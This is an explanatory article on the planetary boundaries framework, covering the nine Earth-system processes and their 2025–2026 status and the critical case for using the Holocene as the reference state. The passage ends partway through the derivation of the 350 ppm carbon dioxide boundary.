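# Planetary boundaries and the Holocene as the basis for a safe operating space

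## The planetary boundaries framework in outline

Planetary boundaries are numerical limits on nine environmental processes that human activity is changing worldwide, including climate warming, species loss and the disturbance of rivers and soils. Johan Rockström, then at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and Will Steffen of the Australian National University proposed them in 2009 with 27 other scientists, in a short article in *Nature* and a much longer one in *Ecology and Society*. They expected that humanity could develop safely as long as it kept all nine processes within their limits. According to the latest *Planetary Health Check*, a yearly assessment published by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research since 2024, the world has crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

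### The question and its predecessors

In *Planetary Boundaries*, the longer of the two articles, Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009) asked which "non-negotiable planetary preconditions" humanity must respect to avoid the risk of harmful or even catastrophic environmental change at continental or global scale. They wrote that scientists had until then warned of planetary thresholds in two areas, climate change and the ozone layer. They argued that other processes deserved the same attention, because a system can look steady for a long time while it loses its capacity to absorb shocks, and then change abruptly. Their reference state for judging change was the Holocene, the comparatively stable epoch that began about 11,700 years ago and in which agriculture and complex societies arose.

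The planetary boundaries framework sets limits within which people can choose among many ways of living and running an economy. It does not include a plan for sustainable development, and the question of how societies might stay within the limits was left to later work.

Rockström and colleagues built on four older approaches to environmental limits. The earliest is the safe minimum standard, which the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952. He argued that a society should keep a renewable resource, such as a species or a soil, above the level at which its loss becomes irreversible. Later economists added an exception for cases where the cost of doing so is intolerable. Planetary boundaries resemble these standards in that both set the limit before weighing trade-offs. Another of the four approaches, "limits to growth", shares its name with a 1972 book by Donella Meadows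 and colleagues, who used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to argue that material growth cannot go on indefinitely on a finite planet. Rockström and colleagues accepted that the planet is finite but thought this line of work too sectoral and too focused on reducing side-effects. They wanted to estimate how much room human development has.

The precautionary principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. In the framework, this means setting each limit at the cautious end of the range in which danger might begin. The "tolerable windows" approach came from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of scientists who advise the German government. In 1995 they decided which climatic changes would be intolerable, then worked backwards to the emissions that would avoid them. Rockström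 and colleagues also started from a judgement about unacceptable change and worked back to limits that should prevent it, but they covered eight other processes as well as climate.

They regarded their focus on the physical, chemical and biological processes by which the planet regulates itself as their own advance. This focus drew on ecological economics, which compares the scale of human activity with the Earth's capacity to sustain it, on the study of the planet as a single system, and on research into resilience, the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different state. Several of the 29, such as the economist Robert Costanza and the ecologist Marten Scheffer, had contributed to that earlier research.

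### The basic terms

The *Earth system* is the interacting atmosphere, oceans, ice, land, living things and human activity that together determine the state of the planet. Carbon dioxide from burning coal shows how these parts interact. Land and sea have absorbed about half of the carbon dioxide that people have emitted since industrialisation, according to *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026), an account of the latest assessment in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The rest stays in the air and warms the planet, while the carbon dioxide that dissolves in the sea makes the water more acidic. If drought and fire then weaken the forests, the forests absorb less carbon dioxide and more of it stays in the air.

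Because these processes interact, crossing one boundary may shift the safe position of another. Rockström and colleagues therefore set each boundary on the assumption that none of the others is crossed. Seven have now been crossed, so that assumption fails for all nine, and some of the boundaries may be too generous.

A *control variable* is the measured quantity on which scientists set a limit. For climate change, one control variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, with a boundary of 350 parts per million. The scientists who proposed the framework in 2009 looked for variables that apply across all the subsystems, respond reliably when the process changes and have good data. Few met all three criteria equally well, so the choices were pragmatic. For biodiversity loss, they chose an end result, the rate at which species die out. For ocean acidification, they used a chemical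 stand-in for the effect on marine life, and for phosphorus, they used a human pressure, the amount that flows into the sea.

A *boundary* is the value of a control variable that people choose as the limit. A *threshold* is a point in the system itself at which a small further change produces a large and often irreversible one, and it exists regardless of what people prefer. The two are easily confused, even in the glossary of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, which describes boundaries as "the thresholds that keep life on Earth within a safe operating zone". On the 2009 definitions, a crossed boundary means that the risk has risen above the level the authors judged safe, not that anything has collapsed.

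The *safe operating space* is the set of conditions in which every control variable stays on the safe side of its boundary. The ozone layer, for instance, has an average thickness of 285.7 Dobson units, which is safely above the boundary of 277. But there are nine boundaries, and the planet remains outside the safe operating space as long as any of them is crossed.

### The nine processes today

Caesar, Rockström and many co-authors (2026) published the current assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2026*, on 21 September 2026. The table's last column gives each process's status in that assessment, as reported in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth. The boundaries, high-risk lines and readings come from the institute's 2025 summary. The institute calls the range between the boundary and the high-risk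 line the zone of increasing risk, which the 2009 authors called the zone of uncertainty.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 reading | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 | Crossed, high risk |
| | Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.97 | |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 | Crossed, high risk |
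| | Plant growth taken by people (% of pre-industrial growth) | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| Land system change | Forest remaining (% of original cover) | 75 | 54 | 59 | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Land with disturbed streamflow (%) | 12.9 | 50 | 22.6 | Crossed, increasing risk |
| | Land with disturbed soil moisture (%) | 12.4 | 50 | 22.0 | |
| Biogeochemical flows | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland (million tonnes a year) | 6.2 | 11.2 | 18.2 | Crossed, high risk |
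| | Nitrogen fixed for agriculture (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 | |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 | Crossed, increasing risk |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing (%) | 0 | none | no figure | Crossed, high risk |
| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between the hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 | Within boundary |
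| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 277 | 263 | 285.7 | Within boundary |

Radiative forcing is the extra energy that the planet retains because of human activity. Fixing nitrogen means turning the inert gas in the air into a form that plants can use, as fertiliser factories do, and as crops such as beans do with the help of bacteria. Aragonite is a mineral from which corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells, and they have more difficulty building them when its saturation in seawater is lower. Aerosols are fine particles of soot, smoke and dust. Novel entities are the synthetic chemicals, plastics and other substances that industry has introduced into the environment. The boundary is a minimum for forest, aragonite and ozone, and a maximum for everything else.

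The status of a process can depend on which control variable is used. Carbon dioxide alone would put climate change in the zone of increasing risk, but radiative forcing, at almost twice the high-risk line, puts it in the high-risk zone. The institute's 2025 summary gives no high-risk line or percentage for novel entities. Their limit is zero, and the institute judges that it has been crossed because industry still releases thousands of inadequately tested substances every year. The "2025" readings for fresh water cover the years 2010 to 2019.

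Miljö & Utveckling reports carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million for 2026, and Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), on a companion site to the assessment, reports radiative forcing at 3.1 watts per square metre. Both are still rising. The figure for plant growth is harder to interpret. The institute put the human share at 30 per cent in 2025, while Miljö & Utveckling reports about a quarter from the 2026 edition. Such a large fall in one year would be remarkable, and it would fit badly with Rockström's statement, in Common Dreams' *‘The Diagnosis Is Unambiguous’* (2026), that pressure on all seven crossed boundaries is at its highest recorded level. The method probably changed, since the 2025 figure is a share of pre-industrial growth, whereas the magazine describes the newer one as a share of potential growth. Both figures exceed the high-risk line of 20 per cent.

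The institute works with 13 control variables, while Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) lists 14, apparently because it shows the haze over South Asia separately. That haze is above a proposed regional limit, although the global level is within bounds.

### From three crossed boundaries to seven

In 2009 Rockström and colleagues estimated that humanity had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. Steffen led a 2015 revision that added land system change as the fourth. Katherine Richardson of the University of Copenhagen, another of the original 29, led the next full update in 2023, which counted six because fresh water and novel entities had since been added. The first *Planetary Health Check* also counted six, and The Irish Times' *First planetary health check issues Earth red alert* (2024) reported that ocean acidification would soon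 follow. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025) records that crossing a year later, and the 2026 edition of the *Planetary Health Check* still counted seven.

The planet's apparent decline across these numbers is partly real and partly the result of scientists changing what they counted over time.

Later work filled gaps in the 2009 framework, which had numerical limits for only seven of its nine boundaries. Aerosols and chemical pollution (now called novel entities) had none, so neither could be counted as crossed, however bad conditions were. When scientists later set a limit of zero for untested chemicals, novel entities immediately counted as crossed, although industry had been releasing such chemicals since long before 2009. Scientists also set a limit for aerosols and found that it had not been crossed.

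Other processes acquired new control variables. In 2009 the freshwater boundary was set at 4,000 cubic kilometres a year of water drawn from rivers and other runoff and not returned, and the authors did not consider it crossed. The present boundary concerns the share of land on which streamflow or soil moisture departs from its earlier range. Researchers showed in 2024 that the world had crossed this boundary by the middle of the twentieth century, as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Freshwater change* notes. By the new measure, then, the freshwater boundary had already been crossed in 2009. The land-use boundary also changed, from a maximum of 15 per cent of ice-free land under crops, which the authors thought had not been exceeded, to a minimum of 75 per cent of the original forest remaining.

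The seventh crossing, for ocean acidification, depends partly on a revised baseline. The boundary has always been 80 per cent of the pre-industrial aragonite saturation, but in 2025 the Potsdam scientists raised their estimate of the pre-industrial value, which raised the boundary to 2.86. The ocean's saturation was 2.84, just below the boundary. The new boundary implies a pre-industrial value of about 3.58. If the estimate had been below 3.55, the same ocean would have counted as safe. The ocean is becoming more acidic whichever baseline is used.

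Counting crossed boundaries can also understate deterioration. Nitrogen and phosphorus share one boundary, which was already counted as crossed in 2009 because of nitrogen alone. Phosphorus has since passed its own limit, measured by a new control variable, and farmers now apply almost three times the amount the boundary allows, but the count did not change. It is safer to judge trends by a single control variable with an unchanged boundary. Carbon dioxide is the clearest example. Its boundary has been 350 parts per million since 2009, and its concentration rose from 423 in the 2025 assessment to 426 in the 2026 assessment.

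## The Holocene as the reference state

The planetary boundaries framework starts from an argument about the past. Rockström and colleagues wrote in 2009 that people had organised their societies, technologies and economies around the conditions of the Holocene and had come to depend on them. They concluded that the range of those conditions must serve as "a scientific reference point for a desirable planetary state". Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity*, the short version published in *Nature*, wrote simply of "the desirable Holocene state". They did not number their premises, but the argument runs as follows:

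1. The Earth system stayed within a narrow range of conditions during the Holocene.
2. Agriculture and complex societies arose within that range.
3. Present societies depend on it.
4. Nobody knows of another state of the Earth system that can support them.
5. People ought not to risk leaving it.

Conclusion: the Holocene range is the reference for a desirable planet.

The first four premises are empirical claims, while the fifth is a value judgement. The conclusion does not follow without the fifth, because a state can be old, stable and familiar without being desirable.

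### How stable the Holocene was

Much of the evidence for a stable Holocene comes from ice cores, long cylinders of ice that researchers drill out of Greenland and Antarctica. Snow that falls in colder conditions contains less of the heavy form of oxygen, so the oxygen in each layer indicates how cold it was when the snow fell. Bubbles in the ice contain air from the time.

The ice age before the Holocene was colder and far less stable. Brook, Midgley and colleagues (2025), in *Uncooling the planet*, a paper on conservation in a changing climate, report that carbon dioxide fell as low as 180 parts per million during ice ages. Temperatures over Greenland sometimes jumped by 8 to 16°C over decades or centuries. After the coldest part of the last ice age, carbon dioxide rose gradually to about 270 parts per million, and it was about 280 when industrialisation began. The Holocene had no temperature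 jumps as large as the earlier ones over Greenland.

Global averages varied little during the Holocene. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) puts the variation in global surface temperature at 0.5°C either way between about 9,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution. It also estimates that plants on land took up 55.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year through growth, give or take 1.1 billion (about 2 per cent). *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* (Rockström, 2025) gives the same half-degree margin around an average of 14°C, while *Bounding the Planetary Future*, an essay on the website Resilience, allows a full degree either way. Even a full degree is small compared with the variation over the past 3 million years, when the global temperature ranged from 6°C below the pre-industrial level to 2°C above it, according to *Our future in the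 Anthropocene biosphere* (Folke, Polasky and colleagues, 2021).

These are averages over long periods as well as over the whole globe. The range for plant growth compares the mean of one century with the mean of another, so a run of bad harvests would not show up in it. Temperature records from the sea floor also smooth out short swings. A band of half a degree therefore describes how much the background climate drifted and is a poor guide to how much one year differed from the next.

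Climate scientists disagree about the direction of that drift. *A Reconstruction of Regional and Global Temperature for the Past 11,300 Years* (Marcott, Shakun and colleagues, 2013) combined 73 records, mostly from marine sediments, and found a warm period between about 10,000 and 5,000 years ago, followed by a cooling of about 0.7°C. *Globally resolved surface temperatures since the Last Glacial Maximum* (Osman, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) combined sediment records with a climate model and found a slow warming of about 0.5°C over the past 9,000 years. One suspected cause of the discrepancy is that many of the organisms whose remains record past temperatures grow mainly in the warm season, and northern summers were warmer in the early Holocene. Rockström's temperature curve draws on both studies.

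Both reconstructions show a total change of less than one degree, which is consistent with the premise of a narrow range. Their disagreement matters more for the choice of a starting point for measuring modern warming. If Marcott and colleagues are right, the centuries before industrialisation were among the coldest of the Holocene, and the first half-degree of modern warming only brought back temperatures that earlier farmers had known. Osman and colleagues instead place those centuries among the warmest, in which case almost any further warming exceeds the Holocene range. The 1.2°C of warming that Folke and colleagues reported in 2021 is outside the range in both reconstructions.

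Particular regions can also change greatly while global averages stay steady. Between about 6,000 and 5,000 years ago, the Sahel, the belt of land along the southern edge of the Sahara, changed abruptly from wet to dry. Rockström and colleagues cited this case and acknowledged that rainfall, vegetation and the nitrogen cycle all fluctuated naturally during the Holocene. Keeping the planet within its Holocene range therefore does not guarantee that any one society's region won't become much harder to live in.

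Brook and colleagues raise a different doubt, describing the Holocene as mostly just another interglacial, one of the warm intervals that have regularly separated ice ages. It was neither warmer nor longer than earlier ones, and in their view it stands out mainly because civilisations happened to develop in it. *Reflections on the past and future of whole earth system science*, a tribute to the late Will Steffen, instead treats the Holocene as exceptional. The argument for using the Holocene as a reference requires only that it was stable, even if an earlier epoch was equally stable. Brook and colleagues themselves call the Holocene unusually stable when they explain why complex societies flourished in it.

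#### Did farmers help to keep it stable?

Climate scientist William Ruddiman proposed in *The Anthropogenic Greenhouse Era Began Thousands of Years Ago* (2003) that people were partly responsible for the Holocene's steady climate. In earlier interglacials, carbon dioxide and methane declined after an early peak. In the Holocene, carbon dioxide began to rise again about 8,000 years ago and methane about 5,000 years ago. Ruddiman attributed the rise in carbon dioxide to farmers clearing forests and the rise in methane largely to flooded rice fields. He calculated that the extra gases offset a natural cooling that would otherwise have started new ice sheets in north-eastern Canada.

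Rockström and colleagues disagreed. They accepted that early people changed whole regions through fire and hunting, but saw no clear evidence that people had affected the Earth system as a whole until very recently. They also cited calculations that the Holocene state could last for thousands more years without human pressure. Brook and colleagues, citing the same calculations, put the natural length of the present warm period at around 50,000 years, because the Earth's orbit is now nearly circular. On these figures, an ice age would not have started by now even without early farming. Carbon isotopes provide further evidence against Ruddiman. In *Stable isotope constraints on Holocene carbon cycle changes from an Antarctic ice core*, Elsig, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) attributed most of the rise in carbon dioxide to the oceans and only a small part to changes on land.

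If Ruddiman were right, the Holocene would still have been stable, and people would have as much reason to value it. But its later millennia would not represent a planet free of human influence. The pre-industrial carbon dioxide concentration of 280 parts per million would already include some carbon from cleared forests, and keeping the planet in its Holocene state would mean continuing an old human intervention in the climate.

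### Why farming began when it did

Agriculture almost certainly arose in the Holocene, but it is harder to establish whether Holocene conditions caused it. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger make the best-known case that these conditions did in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001). They argue that farming was impossible in the last cold phase of the Pleistocene, the epoch of repeated ice ages before the Holocene, because the climate was dry, the air held little carbon dioxide and conditions swung sharply over short periods. In their view, once those obstacles disappeared, farming became compulsory in the long run because groups that drew more food from plants could support more people and gradually displaced or converted their neighbours.

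Brook and colleagues describe how low carbon dioxide would have held farming back. Wheat, barley and many other crops use a form of photosynthesis that works poorly when carbon dioxide is scarce. At 180 to 200 parts per million, their wild ancestors grew weakly and gave unreliable yields, so people gained little by planting them instead of gathering food. Experiments suggest that yields could have increased substantially as the concentration rose towards 270 parts per million. Farming then began independently in several parts of the world. Brook and colleagues add that many large animals had died out or become rare by then, which gave hunters another reason to try growing food.

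Climate alone does not easily explain why agriculture began in the Holocene. In the previous interglacial, about 125,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* had already existed for well over 100,000 years and the air held enough carbon dioxide for cereals to grow well, yet nobody is known to have farmed. A favourable climate may have been necessary for agriculture but was not sufficient. Population density, tools and social organisation presumably had to change as well.

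The causal story also supports a lower limit on carbon dioxide better than an upper one. If scarce carbon dioxide prevented farming in the ice age, farmers need more than about 200 parts per million, but this doesn't show that 400 is too much for them. Brook and colleagues note that extra carbon dioxide can help crops grow and use water more efficiently, though they fear that unstable weather will increasingly outweigh the benefit. Therefore, only the part of Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger's argument about rapid swings applies to the present. Brook and colleagues calculate that people have added about 140 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air in 170 years. At the end of past ice ages, the concentration rose by less than 100 parts per million over millennia.

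### What present societies depend on

A practice may not still require the conditions in which it began. Rockström and colleagues addressed this problem by arguing that Holocene stability led people, for the first time, to invest heavily in their natural surroundings instead of merely exploiting them, and that these investments now tie societies to the conditions for which they were made. For example, irrigation canals are useful only while the river keeps flowing, and a port is useful only while the sea stays near its present level.

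Rockström's 2025 article gives two examples from farming. On the savanna, 20 to 25 rainfalls a year make sowing worthwhile. In the temperate zone, temperatures of about 15°C in May give crops about 120 days to ripen before the September harvest. These patterns are local and seasonal, but the evidence for a stable Holocene consists largely of global averages. A steady global temperature makes reliable seasons more likely but does not guarantee them, as the drying of the Sahel shows.

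Folke and colleagues cite a projection that within 50 years, between 1 and 3 billion people could be living outside the climate in which most people have lived for the past 6,000 years. The projection measures exposure to unfamiliar conditions and does not rule out that these people could adapt or move, though either would be an enormous undertaking for so many people.

#### The objection from nitrogen

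Present societies depend on having left the Holocene range for at least one of the nine processes. Richardson and colleagues take the Holocene value of human nitrogen fixation to be zero and estimate that people now fix 190 million tonnes a year, against a boundary of 62 million. Most of this nitrogen is used to grow food. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated that fertiliser made from industrially fixed nitrogen feeds about half of the world's population. Returning human nitrogen fixation to its Holocene value would starve billions of people unless farming and diets changed radically first.

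According to Folke and colleagues, the world's population was about 1 billion in 1800, 2 billion in 1930 and 4 billion in 1974, and was approaching 8 billion when they wrote. Holocene conditions never supported anywhere near 8 billion people without synthetic fertiliser and fossil fuels.

Defenders of the framework can answer that a society may depend on a practice that is slowly damaging it. Nitrogen that runs off fields, for example, chokes lakes and coastal waters. This is a fair answer, but it means that the general claim that societies depend on "the Holocene" is not enough, because present societies depend on a climate close to that of the Holocene and on a nitrogen supply far outside it. Each variable needs its own case for staying near its Holocene value. Rockström and colleagues conceded this in practice when they set the nitrogen limit well above zero.

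#### The only state that supports us?

The claim that the Holocene is the only state known to support modern societies recurs throughout this literature. *Bounding the Planetary Future* makes this claim, and *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, a later study that extends the framework to justice, makes it in almost the same words.

The claim that the Holocene is the only state known to support contemporary societies is, strictly speaking, false. They now live outside it, with more than 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and a temperature above the Holocene range. But Richardson and colleagues point out that parts of the Earth system are increasingly out of balance with these new conditions and that the planet is still changing in response. Large ice sheets, for example, take centuries or longer to adjust to a warmer climate. Industrial societies have so far survived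 the early stages of a departure from the Holocene, but whether they could survive the conditions that today's atmosphere would eventually produce is unknown.

The premise is easier to defend as a statement about this ignorance. Rockström writes that the world is heading for at least 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, and that there is no evidence such a planet could offer a dignified life to 8 or 9 billion people. A sceptic could reply that there is no proof it could not. How much the missing evidence matters depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who would change the planet or on those who object. One argument for Rockström's side is that there is only one planet, and some of the changes to it would be irreversible.

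In 2021, Folke and colleagues relaxed the premise that a safe state must be like the Holocene. They hoped to stabilise the Earth system in a state that is safe for humanity, "albeit a warmer state than the Holocene", with a living world that people dominate. They were most concerned about warming beyond 2°C above the pre-industrial level, which would take the planet outside the temperature range of the past 3 million years. Rockström and Steffen, who had helped develop the planetary boundaries framework, were among the co-authors.

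This range is much wider than the half-degree band of the Holocene, and the evidence for it is of a different kind. The planet has been 1 or 2°C warmer before, and the record shows that it could return from those temperatures to cooler ones. Farms and cities did not exist in those earlier warm periods, so the record cannot show how a populous civilisation would fare at such temperatures.

### From a description to a preference

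Even if the first four premises are all true, it does not follow that people should keep the planet as it was. *Ecological limits* (Green, 2021), a survey by a philosopher at Utrecht University, separates descriptive limits, which exist in nature, from normative limits, which people adopt as rules. One kind of descriptive limit is a system's finite capacity to withstand disturbance while remaining in its current state. Science can investigate how much disturbance a system will bear, but Green argues that whether anyone should want it to remain in that state is a question of values.

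For example, fertiliser washing off fields can push a lake from a clear state into a murky one, and either state can persist. Ecologists can estimate how much phosphorus will cause this change, but the estimate doesn't determine which state is better. People prefer clear water because they want to swim, fish or drink, or because they care about the plants and animals that live there.

For the planet as a whole, Green locates the value judgement in the assumption that the Earth system should stay in "a state conducive to human development". Rockström and colleagues were open about this, specifying in a footnote that they were interested in the resilience of states desirable "from a human perspective" and defining unacceptable change by the risks people face when the planet leaves the Holocene.

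Other values could lead to another reference state. Brook and colleagues describe many African savanna plants and animals that flourished when carbon dioxide was scarce. When it is plentiful, trees and shrubs grow faster and withstand fire better, and they crowd out the grasses on which grazing animals depend. Someone who cared above all about these species might choose an ice-age atmosphere over that of the Holocene. Brook and colleagues do not propose this. They want conservationists to stop treating any single past state as normal and to plan for future conditions, for instance by checking whether animals they release into the wild could tolerate the heat expected by mid-century.

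They also stress that the Holocene was always going to end, but this is a weak objection to preserving it. Rockström and colleagues considered only changes within an "ethical time horizon", short enough to matter for today's decisions and long enough to cover many generations. Warming within this century is well inside that horizon, unlike an ice age tens of thousands of years away.

Most people would accept that humanity should avoid a catastrophe, and for them the step from the first four premises to the conclusion is short. The difficulty is the word "risk", because almost everything people do to the planet carries some risk of pushing it out of its Holocene state, and a strict ban would rule out feeding half the world with synthetic fertiliser. The premise is plausible only in the weaker form that people ought not to run a serious risk of leaving the Holocene state without a sufficiently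 good reason. This version requires further judgements about how much risk is serious and which reasons are good enough, and the history of the Holocene cannot settle either.

In *The Politics of the Anthropocene* (2019), the political theorists John Dryzek and Jonathan Pickering go further, arguing that states, markets and other institutions took shape under Holocene conditions and still take a stable planet for granted. They argue that institutions now need "ecological reflexivity", the capacity to notice changes in the Earth system and rethink their aims in response. If they are right, the Holocene still shows the conditions existing societies were built for, but people should be prepared to revise it as a goal. Folke and colleagues made one such revision when they accepted a warmer target.

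### Three uses of the Holocene

Scientists who work with planetary boundaries use the Holocene in three ways: as the baseline for measuring change, as the state they want to preserve, and as a range of conditions whose edge is the limit. An argument for one use does not automatically support the others.

Richardson and colleagues measure each control variable from a pre-industrial Holocene value, and the centre of their diagram of the nine processes represents average Holocene conditions. This zero point is a convention, like sea level for the height of mountains, and using it does not commit anyone to returning to it. In practice, several of the zero points are only loosely tied to the Holocene. The value for carbon dioxide comes from the epoch's last centuries. The background rate of extinction comes from fossils that are millions of years old, and in 2009 Rockström and colleagues compared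 the ozone layer at each latitude with its thickness between 1964 and 1980.

The state to be preserved is harder to define, because it is more than a list of measurements. Rockström pictures it as a ball in a deep cup. Volcanic eruptions and other shocks move the ball, but it returns to the bottom unless it goes over the lip. The Holocene record shows where the ball has rolled but not where the lip is, which may be well beyond that range. Rockström warns that human pressure is now making the cup shallower, which would bring the lip closer.

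For this reason, wanting to preserve the Holocene state does not make the edge of the Holocene range the right limit. The clearest case is carbon dioxide, whose boundary of 350 parts per million is a quarter above the pre-industrial level. People would have crossed a limit at the edge of the range soon after they began burning coal on a large scale. Richardson and colleagues equate 350 parts per million with about 1°C of warming. A planet exactly at the climate boundary would therefore be warmer than their half-degree band, but the framework would still class its climate as safe.

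Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that they set most boundaries outside the Holocene range. They justify this by the Earth system's capacity to absorb disturbance, based on models and the behaviour of earlier interglacials. They judge that the planet would probably stay in a Holocene-like state if people respected all the boundaries at once, which is not currently the case. The carbon dioxide boundary of 350 ppm came from evidence about polar ice sheets in much older and warmer periods, so the Holocene's stability alone was not enough to set it.

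The table compares the pre-industrial values with the boundaries that Richardson and colleagues used in 2023. The Potsdam Institute has since revised several of these figures.

| Control variable | Pre-industrial value | Boundary in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 280 | 350 |
| Radiative forcing (watts per square metre) | 0 | +1.0 |
| Extinctions per million species per year | 1 | 10 |
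| Forest remaining (% of original cover) | 100 | 75 |
| Nitrogen fixed by people (million tonnes a year) | 0 | 62 |
| Aragonite saturation of surface seawater | 3.44 | 2.75 |
| Ozone in the stratosphere (Dobson units) | 290 | 276 |
| Difference in haze between the hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Land with disturbed streamflow (%) | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Land with disturbed soil moisture (%) | 9.8 | 11.1 |
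| Untested synthetic chemicals released (%) | 0 | 0 |

Fresh water is the only process whose boundary is set at the upper end of its pre-industrial range. Before industrialisation, some land was always unusually wet or dry by local standards. The typical share of land affected was 9.4 per cent for streamflow and 9.8 per cent for soil moisture. Richardson and colleagues set both boundaries at the 95th percentile of pre-industrial conditions, the level that the disturbed area exceeded only 5 per cent of the time. The boundary for synthetic chemicals is their pre-industrial value of zero.

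The 2009 freshwater boundary limited water consumption to nearly ten times the pre-industrial figure of 415 cubic kilometres a year that Rockström and colleagues listed in the *Nature* article. Crossing it would have meant that people were using enough water to raise the risk of ecological collapse in large regions. The present boundary is crossed when rivers and soils are disturbed over a larger area than was usual before industrialisation, which is easier to establish from data but is weaker evidence of danger.

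## Thresholds, boundaries and zones of uncertainty

The Holocene record alone cannot determine the boundaries, so Rockström and colleagues looked for points at which parts of the Earth system would change abruptly or dangerously, and set each limit some way short of them. For climate change, for example, they used evidence about ancient ice sheets to set a limit of 350 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide.

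### Processes with and without a global threshold

In their longer 2009 article, Rockström and colleagues gave the retreat of Arctic sea ice as an example of a threshold. Ice reflects sunlight, while the darker water beneath absorbs it. Once warming melts some of the ice, the exposed water warms further and melts more. People can choose how close the Arctic comes to the point where this loss accelerates, but not where that point lies.

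The article's diagram of a boundary has two versions because some processes have no known threshold at global scale. One version shows a process with a global threshold, which lies somewhere inside the zone of uncertainty. The other shows a slow variable, which changes gradually and weakens a system's capacity to absorb shocks. In both versions, the boundary is where people would first enter the zone of uncertainty.

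Land use is a slow variable. When farmers clear forest, the land stores less carbon, and the extra carbon in the air pushes the climate towards its own thresholds. Clearing can also tip a particular forest or lake into a different state, and many such local changes at once could become a global problem. Climate change mostly works in the opposite direction, with a change in the whole atmosphere affecting particular regions.

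The zone of uncertainty therefore means something different for a slow variable. Where a threshold exists, the zone is the range in which scientists think it lies, and better measurements could narrow it. Without a threshold, the zone is the range in which damage becomes dangerous. Measurements can show how much damage to expect at each level of the variable, but people still have to decide how much damage is dangerous.

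Rockström and colleagues placed the boundary for a slow variable differently in their two 2009 articles. In the longer article, they placed it at a safe distance from the dangerous level, but in the *Nature* version they placed it "at dangerous levels", which would leave no safety margin. The longer version is probably what they meant, because the *Nature* article is an edited summary and its wording conflicts with the rule they used to place their boundaries.

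### The placement rule and its judgements

Rockström and colleagues placed every boundary at what they judged to be the low-risk end of its zone of uncertainty. For quantities that should stay high, such as forest cover, this is the high end of the range. They called this approach conservative and risk-averse. Steffen and colleagues, who revised the framework in 2015, added that a margin gives societies time to react. The climate responds slowly to changes in the atmosphere, so a society that waited for clear signs of an approaching threshold could be too late to avoid crossing it.

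The rule depends on several value judgements, as its authors acknowledged, including how much risk the world is willing to take. A society that accepted more risk could set its limit inside the zone, while a more cautious one could set it well before the zone begins.

Setting boundaries also requires judging how long people may exceed a limit. A brief overshoot might do little harm even where a long one would push the system past its threshold. Rockström and colleagues reported significant uncertainty about how long is too long, and their boundaries do not include a maximum duration.

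In their account, the position of a boundary also depends on how well the affected societies can cope. Their example was the ability of coastal communities to withstand rising seas later this century. By this reasoning, the safe concentration of carbon dioxide would depend partly on sea walls and on how easily people can move inland. But their calculation of the climate boundary includes no estimate of any society's ability to cope.

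The researchers also set an "ethical time horizon" to limit how far ahead they looked. They gave less weight to a widespread loss of oxygen in the deep ocean, for instance, because people were unlikely to trigger it for more than 1,000 years. The horizon applies to when a change becomes unavoidable, so an ice sheet that took 2,000 years to melt could still fall within it if this century's emissions made the melting inevitable.

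Rockström and colleagues contrasted their approach with the goal of limiting warming to 2°C, which governments were discussing at the time. That goal combined projections of damage with value judgements about which damage was acceptable and political judgements about what was realistic. Rockström and colleagues based their own boundary on what they thought necessary to avoid critical thresholds, and expected that staying within it would very probably also keep warming below 2°C. Their approach left out political feasibility but still required judgements about risk and time.

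### How ancient ice led to 350 parts per million

Rockström and colleagues gave three reasons for setting the climate boundary at 350 ppm of carbon dioxide. They thought climate models underestimated long-term warming, they wanted to preserve the large polar ice sheets, and they saw signs that parts of the planet were already leaving their Holocene state. Carbon dioxide was at 387 ppm, Arctic summer sea ice was retreating rapidly, and Greenland and West Antarctica were losing ice. These observations suggested that 387 ppm was too high, but they did not show that the limit should be 350 ppm.

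That figure came from *Target Atmospheric CO2* (2008), a study led by James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA and one of the 29 scientists behind the planetary boundaries framework. Hansen, Sato and colleagues first compared the Holocene with the coldest part of the last ice age, 20,000 years ago. Larger ice sheets and other changes to the land surface had reduced the energy that the planet retained by about 3.5 watts per square metre, and lower concentrations of greenhouse gases had reduced it by another 3 watts. This total reduction of 6.5 watts accompanied a cooling of about 5°C, or roughly three-quarters of a degree per watt. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so it should warm the planet by about 3°C.

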